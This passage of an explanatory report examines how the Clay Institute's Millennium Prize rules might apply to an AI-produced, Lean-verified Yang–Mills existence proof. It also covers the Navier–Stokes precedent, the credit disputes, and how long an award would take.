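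The Institute can relax these conditions if experts it chooses in the field advise that a published solution is likely to be correct. Its Scientific Advisory Board then makes a recommendation, and its Board of Directors decides. A Lean proof should make it much easier for the experts to give that advice, though they would still have to confirm that the theorem answers the official problem.

### Two years and general acceptance

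At least two years must pass after publication in a qualifying outlet. During that time, mathematicians around the world must examine the solution rigorously, and it must gain general acceptance. The Institute looks for evidence of acceptance in conferences, awards, and articles and books by independent researchers. It does not respond to requests for recognition. The rules' drafters thought such requests would be unnecessary because a plausible solution would be "effectively unmissable".

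Only one solution has completed such a process. Between November 2002 and July 2003, Grigori Perelman posted three papers online that together proved the Poincaré conjecture, a characterisation of the three-dimensional sphere. The papers totalled fewer than 70 pages and left out many details, and Perelman never submitted them to a journal. Between 2006 and 2008, three teams of mathematicians published full accounts of the proof, each hundreds of pages long. The Institute announced the award in March 2010. Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) puts the process at more than seven years.

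Perelman's case suggests that OpenAI need not write the journal version itself. Others can publish the detailed account, as long as the Institute accepts this. The original rules allowed for such exceptions.

After Perelman posted his argument, though, readers still had to find out whether it was correct, and they came to understand it by filling in the details. OpenAI's proof has already been verified in Lean, but few people understand it. Someone might therefore argue that a Lean proof deserves general acceptance at once, and that a two-year examination no longer serves a purpose.

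The Clay Mathematics Institute disagrees. In its statement of 4 December 2026, it acknowledged that it wrote the rules when formal verification was much less developed, but maintained that their principles remain valid. Those principles cover both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". Two weeks earlier, Levent Alpöge had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with a formal verification. The Institute wrote that the path from that proof to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous.

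The word "understanding" does not appear in the 2018 rules, but the Institute has sole authority to interpret them. A proof that everybody knows to be correct may therefore have to wait for the prize until mathematicians can explain why it works. For Yang–Mills theory, people will probably need to understand the construction anyway to build a proof of the gap on it, so this condition adds less work than it otherwise would.

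The Institute has issued no written statement on OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem. Its two statements since September concern the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. Its news page carried no items between 11 September and 2 December, when it announced an interview with its president, Martin Bridson, on the podcast Numberphile about what AI might mean for the future of the prizes.

The Clay Institute has not commented on Yang–Mills theory because OpenAI has not announced that it settled the entire problem. The Institute responded to two announcements that someone had settled an entire Millennium problem.

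### The Institute's own examination

Once a solution is generally accepted and the two years have passed, the Institute decides whether it merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a special advisory committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the area, which must report "within a reasonable time". The Institute then makes the final decision. It may consult its Scientific Advisory Board at any stage but need not follow the advice.

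The committee led by David Gross has no formal part in this process. One of its members, Arthur Jaffe, founded the Institute with the financier Landon Clay in 1998, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), but the committee's verdict is not the Institute's. The favourable verdict on existence is still good evidence that the construction will gain acceptance, and the Institute may take it into account.

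The two committees would also differ in how much they disclose. Gross's group has published its findings and criticisms, but the Institute keeps its deliberations confidential for fifty years unless both its boards agree to release them, and it owes no explanation to the people whose work it evaluates. This could be frustrating for Yang–Mills theory, because the official problem description leaves room for disagreement. If the Institute thought, for example, that a proof covered too few local operators, mathematicians might learn only that it had made no award.

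### What if there is no gap?

A proof that Yang–Mills theory has no mass gap could also win the prize. The rules treat the problems differently here. For the Navier–Stokes equations and the P versus NP problem, an answer in either direction counts as a solution. For the others, including Yang–Mills theory, the Institute evaluates a counterexample by the same procedure as a proof and then chooses between two outcomes:

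- If the counterexample effectively resolves the problem, the Institute may award the full prize.
- If the problem survives once someone has reformulated it or removed a special case, the Institute may give a small prize, whose amount it sets. This money comes from other funds, so the million dollars remains available.

The official problem asks for a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group, there is a Yang–Mills theory with a gap. Refuting this requires a group for which *no* qualifying theory has a gap, so a single theory without one is not enough. If someone proved that one infinite-volume limit of OpenAI's SU(3) construction contained massless particles, but the limit is not unique, another limit might still have a gap and the official statement could still be true for SU(3). The missing proof of uniqueness is therefore an obstacle to a refutation, and may also complicate a proof.

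A refutation for one group might earn only the small prize. If the gap failed only for the exceptional group E₈, the Institute could remove E₈ and leave the problem open for the remaining groups. If it failed for every group, the problem would be settled. The hardest case to judge would be a failure for SU(3) alone, which is one exception among infinitely many groups but the one for which physicists most want an answer. The rules leave that decision to the Institute.

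None of this is likely, given how strongly simulations support the gap. For every group it covers, OpenAI's theorem also rules out another possible refutation, a proof that four-dimensional Yang–Mills theory has only a trivial continuum limit.

### What happened with Navier–Stokes

OpenAI had solved another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations, seven weeks before it announced the Yang–Mills result. These equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem is whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The official description contains four statements, A to D, and proving any one of them solves the problem. According to A and B, the flow always stays smooth if no outside force acts on the fluid. According to C and D, the flow stops being smooth for at least one combination of a smooth starting flow and a smooth force.

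OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents proofs of statements C and D. In the proofs, a fluid that starts at rest and is driven by a smooth force reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began, and another model took 17 more hours to write and check a Lean version.

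Scientific American reported that the proof solves the problem "as written", but that many experts think of the problem without an outside force. Some may therefore feel that OpenAI found a loophole, and nobody knows whether its method works without the force. The Clay Mathematics Institute wrote only that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its process was "deliberately unhurried".

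How the Institute resolves this will matter for Yang–Mills theory too. If it accepts statement C because the official description allows a force, it will have judged a solution by the written text, and by the same standard a Yang–Mills proof should not have to establish that the theory is unique. If the Institute instead gives weight to what experts had in mind, a proof could meet the formal statement and still face requirements that Jaffe and Witten did not write down. The comparison is limited because the Yang–Mills conditions on local operators and short distances lack the mathematical precision of statement C.

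OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize. It gave no detailed reason, writing only that it released the result to report on its models' progress. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the decision the same way. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* took the decision as a sign of doubt, reasoning that a company with an unambiguous solution would gladly claim the money.

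That inference is weak. OpenAI stated outright that its proof resolves the problem, and the prize is small by the company's standards. Daily Baltic cites an estimate that the computing and electricity cost at least $10 million, ten times the prize.

It is also unclear what declining to claim the prize would change. The prize requires no application, and Perelman was offered it without seeking it. If someone publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in a suitable journal, the Institute can evaluate it whatever OpenAI intends, though OpenAI can still refuse the money.

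The dispute over credit began immediately. Levent Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to prove a similar breakdown, also with an outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. According to The Next Web, Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had followed directions from their unpublished work.

OpenAI denied this. It said that a rumour about a solution had prompted its effort, that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differed significantly. It acknowledged that the pair had proved the Euler result with a force first. But it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. A Lean proof cannot help settle such a question, because it contains no record of where the ideas came from.

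Buckmaster insisted that the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, according to Scientific American, and wrote that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

### Who would share a Yang–Mills prize?

The Institute can give a prize to one person or divide it among several solvers or their heirs. It also gives "special attention" to whether a solution depends crucially on insights published earlier. If so, it may mention the earlier work in the prize citation or include its author in the award. The rules contain no formula for dividing the prize.

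Suppose that in a few years a mathematician proves the mass gap for the theory OpenAI constructed, relying on OpenAI's existence theorem. This mathematician would have the strongest claim to the prize, because the gap proof would turn an ineligible result into a complete solution. OpenAI's theorem could count either as half of the solution or as earlier work on which the solution depends. The wording of the problem supports the first view, since it asks for both existence and a mass gap. One reason for the second view is that the gap proof would probably need major new ideas.

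Perelman's case is the only precedent. He built on a programme, begun by Richard Hamilton in the 1980s, of gradually deforming a curved space until its shape becomes recognisable. The original rules had much the same provision on earlier work, but the Institute offered the prize to Perelman alone. He turned it down, and Daily Baltic reports that he objected to the decision not to honour Hamilton as well. The Institute later used the money for a research position for young mathematicians in Paris.

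This suggests that the Institute favours the person who completes a proof, though one case is weak evidence. OpenAI's claim to the prize would be stronger than Hamilton's in one respect, because the existence theorem would be an explicit part of the official problem, whereas Hamilton supplied a method and many of the important results. The claim would be weaker if the gap proof constructed the infinite-volume theory afresh and used only OpenAI's estimates in a finite box. OpenAI would have no claim if someone proved both parts without using its work.

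Another difficulty is who would receive OpenAI's share. The rules refer to persons, solvers and heirs, and they do not mention AI. A model has no legal personality, so it cannot own a prize. A company might be eligible, because the rules define eligibility through a section of the US tax code in which "person" can include a corporation. The people who ran the model are also candidates, but their contribution is hard to assess even for Navier–Stokes, where OpenAI described its procedure in some detail:

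- OpenAI wrote that its internal system had produced the proof. Its staff chose which statements each group of agents should attempt, moved agents to the most promising problem, and passed useful ideas between groups.
- Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits mathematicians at OpenAI, with the agents working under their direction.
- The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper names OpenAI as its author but acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.
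- Daily Baltic reports that several mathematicians coordinated the agents but did not contribute as experts on the subject.

OpenAI has released much less about how it obtained the Yang–Mills proof, so the Institute would have even less to go on.

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, theHigherGeometer imagined the Institute giving the prize to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, because their programme had led to the proof and an AI cannot receive it. One could similarly argue for giving the Yang–Mills prize to Tadeusz Balaban, or to Magnen, Rivasseau and Sénéor, if OpenAI's construction turns out to rest on their work. But the rules allow for the "inclusion" of earlier authors in an award, which most naturally means that they share it with whoever solved the problem. They could share it with a human mathematician who proved the gap, but if an AI also proved the gap, the Institute would have to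 stretch the provision or make no award.

The missing credit in OpenAI's material could also keep whoever eventually solves the problem from receiving the prize. If the Institute cannot decide who deserves credit for a solution, it may decide not to award the prize. It can reconsider if new information emerges, but only after another two years. Anyone who builds a proof of the mass gap on OpenAI's construction therefore has a reason to trace where the construction's ideas came from.

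### The earliest possible date

If a journal published a complete solution in 2027, the Institute could begin examining it two years after the publication date, in 2029 at the earliest. Its special committee would then need time to report, and the winner would receive the money within 90 days of hearing the result.

An award would almost certainly take longer. A proof posted online in January 2027 would still have to be refereed, and the two-year minimum wait would start only when a journal published it. Perelman's case took seven years and four months from the first posting to the award. At that pace, the Institute would announce the prize in about May 2034. Lean could shorten the checking considerably, but not the wait.

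Publishing the existence theorem before the mass gap is proved would probably not start the two-year waiting period, which begins when a "Proposed Solution" is published. Under the rules, only a complete solution qualifies as one. If the existence proof appeared in a journal in June 2027 and a proof of the gap followed in March 2030, the Institute could first consider the combined solution in March 2032.
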